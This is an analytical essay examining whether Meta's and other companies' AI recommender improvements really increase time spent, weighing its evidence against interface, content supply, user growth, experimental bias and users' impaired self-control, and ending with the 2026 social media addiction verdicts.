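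By July 2026 Meta was also using a large language model to label every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram by characteristics such as topic and tone. The ranking system can use these labels as inputs. A recommender that relies on behavior has little data on a video that only six people have seen. If the video is labeled as a calm, step-by-step guide to repairing a wooden canoe, the system can immediately recommend it to people who like similar videos. Li gave no separate figure for the labels' effect, so we can't tell how much of the extra time they account for.

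Meta also uses language models as agents that evaluate content quality, detect trends and test ranking changes. Li said that the number of launches from these "ranking agents" grew in the first half of 2026. More launches could increase the total gain in a quarter even if each one added no more than before. In that case, AI would be speeding up the search for improvements without giving the recommender a more powerful way to hold attention.

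Faster indexing and better predictions for new videos let Meta recommend posts sooner. Same-day posts made up more than 30% of recommended Reels on Instagram in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, almost 45% were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points in three months. Part of any gain in time spent may therefore come from having newer posts to recommend rather than from better ranking. Stronger models don't necessarily lead to more recommendations of new posts, since views of newly posted videos fell sharply when Kuaishou introduced the second version of OneRec.

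Meta's newest change is to rank sequences of Reels instead of scoring each one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer would watch one cooking video for 30 seconds, another for 28 and a football clip for 24. A model that scores them separately puts the two cooking videos first. But if the viewer would watch the second cooking video for only 20 seconds right after the first, the two would total 50 seconds, while the first cooking video followed by the football clip would total 54. A model that scores sequences can pick the pair with the higher total.

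Li credited the rise of over 4% in Reels time partly to this architecture and partly to "richer watch time signals". Those signals may only be inputs that gave the model better information. If the model was also trained to predict them, Meta may have moved its objective closer to watch time, and the rise would reflect both a stronger model and a different goal.

### How much weight the figures can bear

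Only Meta has the experiments, and it would risk shareholder lawsuits if it made up results, so the launch figures probably come from real tests. But Li and Zuckerberg choose which results to present to people deciding whether to own the company's shares. In July 2026 Meta expected capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion that year, and investors wanted evidence that the money was well spent.

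Meta changes which metric it reports from one earnings call to the next. For Facebook, it reported a lift in total time, then in views, then in video time in the US and Canada, and in July 2026 it gave only yearly growth. For Threads, it reported lifts of 10% and 20% in consecutive quarters, but gave no such figure in its prepared remarks in April or July 2026. A company that reports each metric only after a good quarter can show large gains on every call, even if its typical gains are modest.

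Reels time is the only Instagram launch metric that appears twice, with a 10% lift in the first quarter of 2026 and just over 4% in the third. Two quarters are too few to establish that this gain is shrinking or that the Threads gain is growing, though the figures look that way. The "relevance launches" that Li credited in the third quarter may also be a narrower group of changes than the "ranking improvements" of the first.

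Some of the metrics are also poor measures of time spent. People can view 7% more posts without spending more time if they skim faster, as they did when Facebook turned off most of its ranking in 2018. In July 2026 Li reported over 80% retention among people who use "Shape Your Feed", a tool for adjusting recommendations on Facebook. She didn't say over what period, or whether retention meant still using the tool or just the app, and people who adjust their feed were probably committed users already.

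Even an increase that launches caused may not come from a better model. On the January 2026 call, Li attributed the 7% rise in Facebook views to "ranking and product efforts". Meta's *2026* (2026), a post on the company's website, attributes the same 7% to ranking improvements alone. Product work can include a new button or a different layout, so the post credits the recommender with an increase that may have come partly from design changes.

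Time added to one part of an app can also come from another part. Say someone spends 60 minutes a day on Instagram, 30 of them on Reels (again, invented numbers). A 10% increase adds 3 minutes of Reels. If 2 of those minutes would otherwise have gone to Stories and the main feed, total time rises by 1 minute, or 1.7%. Meta gave the 10% figure for Reels but no corresponding figure for Instagram as a whole.

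The rise in sessions covers all of Instagram, but it is tiny for any one person. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time every 67 days. If 2 billion daily users did the same, that would add 30 million sessions a day, which helps explain why Meta thought the rise worth announcing. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) discussed the announcement alongside lawsuits that accuse the company of addictive design.

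It would take about 64 releases of that size to raise sessions by 10% in a year, assuming their effects didn't overlap. This was the largest Reels ranking release Meta had ever made, so increases in sessions alone seem unlikely to explain the yearly growth in Instagram time. Li said time spent rose particularly strongly in the same release, but she didn't give the number. If time rose by much more than 0.15%, far fewer releases would be enough to explain the growth. Otherwise, much of it must have come from other launches or from causes outside the recommender, such as more users or a larger supply of videos.

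The quarterly gains Meta reports from launches can't be added together to estimate how much more people watch. Video time on Facebook worldwide grew by more than 8% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but by only 9% over the full year to the second quarter of 2026. If both figures use the same definition, the other three quarters of that year added only about 1% in total, even though Meta reported gains from launches in at least two of them. The launches may still have worked, because video time might have fallen without them, and some of the 8% jump could be seasonal.

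Time per user is a better measure for the strong argument than total time, because it excludes growth in the number of users. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that 3% more people used at least one of Meta's apps each day than a year earlier. The record for time per Instagram user therefore suggests that the average person was using the app more. However, a record could mean a rise of 0.5% or 15%, and the statement does not separate the effect of recommendations from the other causes.

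Li described the growth in time and reshares after the July release as a sign of "better content-to-user matching". Reshares are some evidence for this, since people usually pass on a video because they think a friend will like it. Time spent is much weaker evidence because more compulsive content would also raise it, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

### "Healthy scaling laws"

In July 2026 Li told investors that Meta had continuously pretrained a large model on recommendation data while "observing healthy scaling laws in the process". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns before engineers adapt it to a particular task.

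She didn't say whether Meta had increased the model's size, data or computing power, or by how much. She also didn't say what improved, though it was probably the prediction of logged behavior, as in the published scaling laws. She didn't say whether the curve was approaching a ceiling, as Netflix's did for short-term engagement, and she reported no live test of the model. We therefore can't tell from her remark how much more time people would spend with larger models.

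Meta came closest to linking computing power with user behavior in advertising. In late 2025 it doubled the number of chips it used to train GEM, its main model for ranking ads, and adopted a new architecture that processes longer sequences of user behavior. Together, the changes raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. We can't separate the effect of the extra chips from that of the new architecture, and more ad clicks don't necessarily mean more time on the app.

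The pretrained model is part of Meta's plan for a new generation of recommenders. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li said the company wants to identify posts by semantic IDs and eventually replace the current chain of stages with a single generative model, as Kuaishou did with OneRec. Meta's model would choose both posts and ads. Meta had only begun early validation and planned to add components to its existing system as they became ready. The gains in the table are therefore weak evidence of what a complete system would do on Instagram.

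Analysts asked about future gains on both July calls. One asked how far along Meta was in using better models and more computing power for recommendations. Li answered that she saw further room for improvement into 2027 and expected it to increase engagement on Facebook and Instagram. If she is right, Meta is not close to the limit of these gains, but this was a forecast from a company defending its spending. Another analyst asked whether the new design could bring more than incremental gains, and whether it would take two or three years. Li explained how the design would work but did not give an expected gain or a date.

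## Separating better models from design, content supply and user growth

Total time on an app is the number of users multiplied by visits per user and minutes per visit. A better recommender can raise all three, but so can many other things. The table lists a measured example of each of the main other causes. Most of these effects are far larger than the 0.1% to 1.7% increase in time spent from new models in most published tests.

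| Cause | Case | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Netflix viewers turn off autoplay | −21 minutes a day |
| Advertising | Facebook shows a test group no ads | +7% time |
| Content supply and format | Instagram adds Reels | +48% time |
| Objective | Facebook shows fewer viral videos, among other changes | about −5% time |
| User growth | Facebook in 2017 | +14% daily users |
| Loss of a rival | TikTok goes offline in the US for half a day | +58% to +72% time on Instagram |

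### Autoplay and advertising

Netflix's autoplay starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer stops it. Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, measured how much viewing autoplay adds. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 76 US subscribers who watched at least three times a week, and had a random half of them turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, including those from the six months before the study, and shared them with the researchers.

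In those six months, they had watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Both groups watched more during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by 21 minutes a day less than the control group. Its sessions also shortened by 17.6 minutes relative to the control group's, and its pauses between episodes lengthened by 24 seconds. The time between sessions didn't change significantly, so autoplay seems to lengthen visits without prompting new ones.

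Twenty-one minutes is about 40% of what participants had been watching, whereas Netflix's 60-day bundle of recommender updates raised hours viewed by 0.37%. The 40% is a rough figure because each group had only 38 people, all fairly regular viewers. Several participants also said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and the records don't show whether anyone was awake, so some of the extra minutes may have had no viewer. Still, even a tenth of the measured effect would be about ten times the gain from the bundle, and starting the next episode of a series doesn't require a model of anyone's tastes.

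Advertising reduces the time people spend on Facebook. The company withholds ads from a small group of users, who spend 7% more time on the service. The figure comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (November 2025), which rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta holds a monopoly. Meta could therefore increase time spent somewhat just by showing fewer ads.

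### Short videos from strangers

According to the District Court, by January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on posts from friends. Most of their Instagram time went to Reels, which come entirely from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Reels' share of that time had more than tripled in two years.

The court credits AI with finding the right video among millions, but also lists causes outside the recommender. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and faster, cheaper mobile data let them watch video anywhere. People also began to post less in public and send more private messages, which left Instagram short of friends' posts to show.

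To measure the effect of Reels, Instagram withheld the feature from a control group. Users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had affected time spent nearly as much.

The 48% doesn't isolate the effect of the supply of videos, because Reels also brought a new format, a recommender for strangers' videos and fewer ads. Fewer ads probably account for little of it, since removing every ad from Facebook adds only 7%. The recommender's share is harder to work out, because the videos and the recommender make each other more useful. Suppose a company tested an old and a new model, each with an old and a new supply of posts (the minutes per day are invented).

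| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' posts only | 40 | 42 |
| Friends' posts and strangers' videos | 50 | 60 |

The new model adds 2 minutes with the old supply and 10 with the new one. Of the 20-minute increase from the first cell to the last, 2 minutes come from the new model alone, 10 from the new videos alone, and 8 from the two together. Crediting the model with either 2 minutes or 10 is therefore defensible. Meta's growth figures for the years when Reels was expanding have the same ambiguity, and Meta hasn't published the other cells.

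### Facebook's change of objective

At the end of January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that changes it made in the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. WGBH's *We're spending less time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg says that's great* (2018) puts the reduction at about 5% of the total. That is about two minutes a day for each of 1.4 billion daily users.

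This reduction came before Facebook's better-known 2018 change, which put posts from friends and family ahead of those from publishers and brands. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reports that time spent on Facebook was already falling when the company announced that change. According to Quartz's *Users are spending 50 million fewer hours on Facebook each day*, Facebook expected the change to reduce engagement further. That was only a forecast, so the 5% applies only to the earlier changes.

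Zuckerberg said the aim was to encourage "meaningful connections" over passive viewing. If so, people spent less time on Facebook because the company had changed its goal, not because its models had gotten worse. A change of goal can also raise use, as YouTube's switch to watch time apparently did. The 50 million hours is Facebook's own estimate, published when the company wanted to show concern for its users' well-being. But Facebook also had a reason not to exaggerate the drop, because investors generally dislike falling use.

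### Users, friends and rivals

Reuters reported that Facebook had 14% more daily users at the end of 2017 than a year earlier. With that much growth, average time per user could have fallen by 5% and total time on Facebook would still have risen by about 8%.

Dividing by the number of users removes this problem, but the average then depends on the mix of heavy and light users. Suppose ten people use an app for 60 minutes a day and ten others use it for 20, an average of 40. If five of the light users quit, the average rises 17%, to about 47 minutes, although nobody is spending more time. Similarly, an influx of light users would lower the average even if nobody else spent less time. A record for time per user, such as the one Meta announced for Instagram in October 2026, can therefore partly reflect a change in who uses the app.

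New users can also increase other people's use by posting things for their friends to read. This network effect is hard to measure because a company can't randomly assign people new friends, but it can vary how much they see from the friends they have. Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and cut it by 20% in others, and time spent hardly changed in either group. This suggests that a few more posts from friends no longer add much time on Facebook. The test doesn't cover private messages or what would happen if most of a person's friends left.

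Competitors can have a much larger effect. India banned TikTok in 2020, and John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern. After nine months, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time in the comparison group hadn't changed. On Instagram, time rose by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group, so Indians spent about twice as much time there as they would have if their use had grown at the comparison group's rate. Some of the difference may have had other causes specific to India, such as a different response to Reels, which Instagram also launched in 2020.

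The rise in Instagram and Facebook use during TikTok's US shutdown in January 2025 has fewer possible explanations. Compared with the same hours on earlier weekends, Instagram use rose by 58% or 72%, depending on the measure, and Facebook use by 10% or 12%. The shutdown lasted half a day, which is too short for a new model or a new supply of videos to explain the jump. Mosseri contrasted the jump with normal work at Instagram, "where we fight for basis points".

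A new competitor can also hide the gains from better models. In 2021 Meta estimated that having TikTok made Facebook users spend 17% to 26% less time on Facebook. Even if a better recommender had increased that time by 5% over the same period, it would still have fallen overall.

Meta presented most of this evidence in its own defense, which depended on showing that people switch easily between apps. The FTC had strong reason to produce contrary measurements, but the court found that the agency offered none.

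### Why the gains from launches don't add up

Random assignment controls for most of these rival causes when a company tests a single launch. It is harder to measure how much the recommender has improved over a year by adding up the successful launches.

Part of the problem is that changes with lucky results are more likely to launch. Lee and Shen studied this at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse* (2018). According to *MUSE* (2025), a later paper on experiment design, they examined how adding up only the significant results inflates the estimated total effect, and proposed a correction.

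For example, suppose a company tests 100 changes, each with a true effect of raising time spent by 0.1%. Random differences between test groups give each measurement a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and the company launches only changes with a measured gain above 0.2%. About 16 will pass, and their measured gains will average about 0.25%. Those measured gains add up to about 4%, but the true gain is about 16 × 0.1% = 1.6%.

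Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, applied a correction to the tests Amazon ran in 2023. It moves each measured lift toward the average for all the changes tested:

corrected lift = w × measured lift + (1 − w) × average true lift

w = (spread of true lifts)² / ((spread of true lifts)² + (standard error)²)

If true lifts average zero and their spread equals the standard error, w is one half, and a measured lift of 0.3% becomes 0.15%. At Amazon, the corrected total for an undisclosed engagement metric was 59% smaller than the plain sum. Across twelve product groups, the reduction ranged from 42% to 80%, so the plain sums were also misleading about which teams had contributed most. Kessler's method assumes that true lifts follow a bell curve, and in simulations it could correct too much or too little when they didn't.

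*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias remains even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample. Larger tests reduce the bias because chance affects their results less. A test on hundreds of millions of people may need only a small correction, and luck could not plausibly produce the 48% from Reels.

The gains from separate launches can also overlap. One update might increase engagement by finding newer videos, and another by better predicting which videos people will finish. If both mostly recommend the same videos, each could add 1% when tested alone, but only 1.3% together. Changes can also reinforce each other, as the model and the videos did in the four-cell example, but two improvements to the same ranking often fill the same spare time.

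Some gains in engagement fade because people may try a redesigned feed out of curiosity and return to their old habits within a month. A two-week test would then record a gain that no longer exists by the end of the year. Other effects grow over time, such as the drop in time spent after Facebook turned off most of its ranking in 2018.

Some of the time people spend on a feature can also come from other parts of the same app. In the Reels test, people who had the feature spent less time on their Instagram feed and slightly less on Stories. Total time still rose by 48%, so Reels mostly added time to the app.

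Tests also assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, which is often false on a social network. As in the experiments with chronological feeds, posts shared between friends can spread the benefit to the control group and make the measured lift too small. The measured lift can also be too large if creators have limited time. When a new ranker leads test users to comment more, creators may answer those comments and neglect the control group's, leaving the control group worse off than before the test.

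Tests on a small share of users also miss a model's effect on how much creators post, which is a larger gap. If a new model gives little-known creators 50% more views from the users who have it, a test on 1% of users raises those creators' total views by only 0.5%, which they won't notice. After a full launch, their views rise by 50% and they may start posting every day, which gives everyone more to watch, a gain the test didn't measure. If a model instead takes views away from new videos, as OneRec's second version did at Kuaishou, the long-run effect could be negative.

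### What a long holdout measures

A holdout avoids several of these errors, and Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation* recommends using one instead of adding up the gains from separate tests. The comparison with the held-out group accounts for overlaps between launches and any fading of their effects so far. It also removes the bias from choosing changes whose first results were high by chance, because the company measures the launched changes together again and reports the result whatever it is.

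Netflix's 60-day test worked this way and covered only the changes to personalization algorithms, so its 0.37% rise in hours viewed is one of the better estimates of what continued work on a mature recommender adds. If Netflix released six such bundles of changes a year, and their gains lasted and did not overlap, viewing would rise by about 2.2% a year. This is an extrapolation, because Aridor and colleagues tested only one bundle.

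Holdouts still miss the spillovers through friends and creators. If the company stops retraining the old model on recent behavior, that model's recommendations get worse, which accounts for some of the gap. A holdout that covers a whole product combines the effects of new models with those of new buttons and layouts. A holdout also has to exist before the launches it measures, as Datadog, which sells testing software, warns its customers. A company that didn't keep one in 2016 can't create one now to measure what ten years of better models have added.

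### Sixty-four small gains

To raise Instagram sessions by 10%, Meta would need about 64 releases like its 2026 one for Reels, which added 0.15%, or 15 basis points. If the gains were fully independent, they would compound to

1.0015^64 ≈ 1.10

Compounding contributes little at this scale, since simply adding the gains gives 9.6%. The other assumptions matter far more.

| Assumption about the 64 launches | Total gain |
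|---|---|
| Each measured gain is real, lasting and independent | 10.1% |
| Real gains are 59% smaller than measured, as at Amazon | 4.0% |
| The same, and overlap and fading remove another quarter (an invented share) | 3.0% |

With Amazon's correction alone, reaching 10% would take about 154 launches. That correction may be too large for Meta, whose tests can include far more people.

Time can also rise by much more than sessions. When Instagram added Reels, people opened the app a little over 10% more often but spent 48% more time on it, so the average visit became about a third longer. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio from other changes. The autoplay experiment found a large change in time with no clear change in how often people came back, and a feature that sends more notifications could raise sessions more than time by prompting many short visits. If the Reels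 ratio did hold for Meta's 2026 release, time would have gone up by about 0.7%, and 13 or 14 such releases would produce a 10% rise.

### One app's gain and total attention

Time that people shift from one app to another doesn't count toward the strong argument, and they shift a lot of it, as they did in the experiments with chronological feeds. List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid a random group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, which reduced their use by about two thirds. Apart from web browsers, YouTube gained the most time, followed by Meta's other app and then TikTok.

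These rankings show which apps gained the time, but not how much of it people spent off their phones. India's ban offers rough evidence on this. exchange4media's *YouTube, Facebook, ShareChat biggest gainers after GOI's Chinese app ban* reports Kantar research showing that average time spent fell by only 6% as people moved to rival services. If that average covers all the apps people used, other apps replaced most of the time Indians had spent on TikTok, and TikTok's recommender had added much less to total use than its viewing figures would suggest.

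Survey evidence is mixed on whether total time on social media is still growing. In October 2025 the Financial Times published about a decade of data from the research company GWI. According to FlowingData's *Passed peak social media, maybe* (2025), use among 16- to 24-year-olds had leveled off and begun to fall, though it was still above two and a half hours a day. North America was an exception, with use still rising. By 2024, use there was 15% higher than in Europe, according to *Has social media finally peaked* (2025), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article.

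British data show a rise instead. *Has social media usage really peaked*, a post by the media agency the7stars, cites a survey in which average daily use went from 1.29 hours to 1.54 hours in 2025, an increase of nearly 20% in a year. Respondents to that survey keep a diary for a week, while GWI's respondents answer questions about their habits. Both surveys depend on what people report, so changes of a few minutes may not be real.

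The GWI data end in 2024, before the large quarterly gains that Meta reported in 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether those gains increased total time. They do cover years when Meta and its rivals were greatly expanding AI recommendations. If better recommenders were steadily increasing the total time people spent, young people's use should have kept rising in those years, unless something else was reducing it. North America fits the strong argument better, but growth there also coincided with the spread of Reels, so the rival explanations for Instagram's growth apply there too.

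## Better matching or exploited self-control

Even after a company has ruled out new formats, extra videos and a lack of competitors as causes, a better model may have increased time spent by finding more of what people wanted or by finding videos that are harder to stop watching. Time spent is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but they predict different results on other measures.

| Measure | Better matching | Exploited self-control | Why it can mislead |
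|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, asked afterwards | Rises | Stays flat or falls | People may report the tastes they would like to have |
| Regret about time spent | Stays flat or falls | Rises | A series someone loves can still cost them sleep |
| Retention | Rises | Rises through habit, then falls if people quit | Both can raise it for years |
| Demand for limits on one's own use | Stays flat or falls | Rises | People who don't notice the problem won't ask for limits |

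A single model launch can both improve matching and exploit users' weak self-control. The strong argument therefore depends on how much of the added time comes from weak self-control, and on whether that share grows as models improve.

### When a better predictor leaves people worse off

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self, the user's average net gain from a session is

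(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term is the gain from items that are useful to the reflective self, and the second is the loss from items the user then consumes on impulse. As before, p measures the pull of impulse, q measures how long the reflective self stays interested, v is the value of a useful item, and W is the value of the time each item takes.

Suppose a service has two kinds of video (the numbers here are invented). The impulsive self always plays another video after a gripping one and never does after a calm one. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, an average of 1/(1 − q) = 5 videos per session are useful. The service trains a model to predict which videos people will follow with another, and shows those with the highest scores. A more accurate model finds more of the gripping videos, so their share of the videos shown, which equals p, goes up.

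| Share of gripping videos | Videos per session | Net gain if both kinds are worth 2 | Net gain if gripping videos are worth 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If both kinds of item are worth the same, a model that raises the share of gripping items from 50% to 75% lengthens sessions by a third and halves the user's gain. The objective stays the same, and only the predictions become more accurate.

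In the last column, the gripping videos are also better than the others. Raising their share to 50% makes people better off, but raising it to 75% cancels the benefit, although sessions get longer both times. Past launches that served people well are therefore weak evidence that the next one will.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in both cases, the mix that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net gain. In this example, that mix has a gripping share of about 83% if the values are equal and about 90% if they aren't. The user quits only past that point, so the shrinking gain doesn't show up in retention. Even a browser extension that reranked posts for the user's benefit would have this problem if it could learn only from their activity.

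The prediction that people eventually quit assumes that, when deciding whether to open the app, they accurately forecast how the session will go. Someone who underestimates their impulses could keep opening the app even though it leaves them worse off.

### How much use people would cut

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for both habit and weak self-control in a randomized experiment. It took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, and covered six platforms.

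The researchers paid people for a limited time to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media today makes people want it more tomorrow. The researchers also let people limit their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. Someone who can stop whenever they want has little reason to restrict themselves in advance, so the drop is good evidence of a self-control problem. Other results suggested that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This makes the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that people forecast accurately look too optimistic.

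Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who uses it for two hours. Participants also reported losing less sleep and using their phones less to procrastinate or distract themselves from anxiety, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*. People in a study about overuse may feel they ought to report such benefits, but the fall in use doesn't depend on what they said.

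The 31% of use attributed to self-control problems is strong evidence against treating all time spent as a measure of what people want. But notifications, habit and a phone within reach can all weaken self-control without any ranking, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of recommenders. People would apparently choose the other 69% on reflection, which is more than one would expect if social media were purely exploitative. The estimate also covers only 2020, so it can't show whether the share has been rising.

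### Users who wish the app did not exist

People can also regret using an app without having a self-control problem. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied college students' use of TikTok and Instagram through experiments in which students' answers had real consequences for them.

The usual way to value a free app is to find out how much money a person would need to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student would need $50 to give up Instagram for a month but would pay $20 for everyone on campus, including her, to give it up together. Much of the $50 compensates her for being left out while the others stay, so it overstates how much she benefits from the app. Compared with a campus where nobody has the app, she values it at minus $20.

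Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern for both platforms. Students' welfare from the platforms was positive by the usual measure but negative once the researchers counted the effects on non-users. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

The student in the example may have excellent self-control and a feed that suits her tastes. Her monthly return to the app would look like successful matching in a retention metric, and a limit on her screen time wouldn't solve her problem. A better recommender could make the trap worse by attracting more of her classmates, but the experiments measured the value of whole platforms, not how much ranking contributes to it. Students may also care more than most adults about what their peers use.

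### What Twitter users wanted to see

A more direct test of ranking is to ask people about the posts it selects. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that each user's ranked timeline would have shown, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then viewed both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

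Readers rated the ranked tweets higher than the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets, which suggests that the ranking suited them better on other subjects. The ranked tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.27), though slightly happier too (0.12).

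The difference in use was much larger, with Twitter users on the chronological holdout seeing about 38% fewer posts a day in 2021. A large difference in use and a tiny one in stated preference would fit ranking that mostly exploited impulses, but the two figures have different units. Ranking could also keep people reading by sparing them a few dull posts in a row, which would barely change an average rating of ten tweets. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

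Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. The researchers reranked each reader's roughly 20 tweets by that reader's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. On reflection, readers may prefer a more comfortable feed, which may not be a better one.

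### The case for better matching

Time spent on an app can understate how much a good recommender helps people, because the recommender also reduces the time they spend searching. Suppose someone spends an hour on a video app, 15 minutes of it looking for something to watch (again, invented numbers). If a better model cuts the search to 5 minutes and the person still spends an hour on the app, they watch for 55 minutes instead of 45. A test of total time spent would show no benefit.

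People seem to search harder when recommendations get worse. Alibaba's customers made more specific searches when the homepage stopped using their personal data, and Facebook users scrolled for longer when the company turned off most of its ranking in 2018. Someone who types a more specific search usually has something particular in mind, which is hard to explain as compulsion. The large targeting effect estimated for Netflix is also consistent with better matching, although that estimate counts anything people play as a match.

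YouTube's 2019 test is better evidence because it compared weaker and stronger models directly. Survey satisfaction rose along with viewing, but satisfaction was part of the objective, so a stronger model might behave differently if watch time were the only goal.

Companies also have a financial reason to avoid some exploits. A subscriber who feels worse off may cancel, and a Facebook user who leaves sees no more ads. In Facebook's two-year test, removing the ranking terms against clickbait and other poor content eventually made people less active, so a company that measured for long enough would want to keep those terms.

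This incentive gives people limited protection. In the table of gripping and calm videos, a company that cared only about retention would accept a gripping share of 80%, since the user still comes back. It would stop raising the share only before the user's gain reached zero. The Twitter researchers predicted that ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, reasoning that companies test their rankings for retention. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, and this was the only one of the researchers' five main hypotheses that the data didn't support.

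Many people also keep a ranked feed when they could switch it off. In the 2023 experiment on X, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed before the study began, though a chronological one was available. If most of them found ranking harmful, we would expect more to leave it, but the ranked feed was the default, and many people never change a default. Someone with a self-control problem may also keep a feed they would be better off without. A choice made after several weeks on each feed, with neither as the default, would be more convincing evidence.

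### Measuring the exploited share

Both explanations therefore have real support, and the strong argument depends on how the balance between them changes as models improve. A company could measure this by randomly assigning users to an old or a new ranking model with the same objective, videos and interface. It would also offer a random half of each group an easy way to limit their own use in advance. The results might look like this, in invented minutes per day:

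| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No limits offered | 100 | 104 |
| Limits offered | 84 | 85 |

The new model adds 4 minutes when people have no way to restrain themselves in advance, but only 1 minute when they do. The exploited share of the gain is

1 − (gain with limits / gain without limits) = 1 − 1/4 = 75%

If the last cell were 88 instead of 85, people would have kept all 4 added minutes, and the share would be zero. Repeating the test with several generations of models would show whether the share rises. It could rise even if each generation added less time than the one before, so the shrinking gains at Netflix don't rule out growing exploitation.

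Limits would miss problems that people don't notice in themselves, so the company should also ask people the next day which videos they regret watching and, after several months, let them choose which recommender to keep. The test would have to run long enough for habits to form and some people to quit.

The experiment would also need about 12,500 people in each of the four groups to reliably detect the 3-minute difference in the example, assuming average daily use varies between users with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. That is far more people than Allcott and colleagues had, but a tiny fraction of Instagram's users.

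Comparing one launch with the next would be harder still. OneRec raised app time on Kuaishou Lite by 1.24%. If self-control problems had caused 31% of use before the launch, that share would rise to 31.8% if they caused all of the added time and fall to 30.6% if they caused none of it. Estimates of the overall share are far too imprecise to detect that difference, so the test should compare models several years apart.

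Some recent studies have done parts of this experiment. In a 60-day comparison published in 2026, Netflix ran an older and a newer recommender on the same service, but its researchers couldn't establish whether the extra titles people played were better or worse. The X experiment, also published in 2026, measured well-being but compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, not an older ranking with a newer one. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to self-control with evidence from their 2020 experiment, so their figure of about one-third describes the recommenders of that year.

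### The addiction cases of 2026

American courts have considered the related question of whether social media companies harmed young people by designing addictive products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a woman known in court papers as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age. The jury awarded $6 million, with $4.2 million owed by Meta and $1.8 million by Google, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta has appealed, ABC News reports in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

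In March, a New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million against Meta (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta said it would appeal. Later that month, it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A second Los Angeles case ended in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

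The Los Angeles verdict establishes, subject to appeal, that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. It is much weaker evidence about the ranking model. K.G.M.'s lawyers had complained about recommendation systems, infinite scrolling and autoplay, according to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. But on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered a question about the "design or operation of Instagram" as a whole, and none about any particular feature. They could therefore have given the same answers if they thought the recommender was harmless and infinite scrolling was dangerous.

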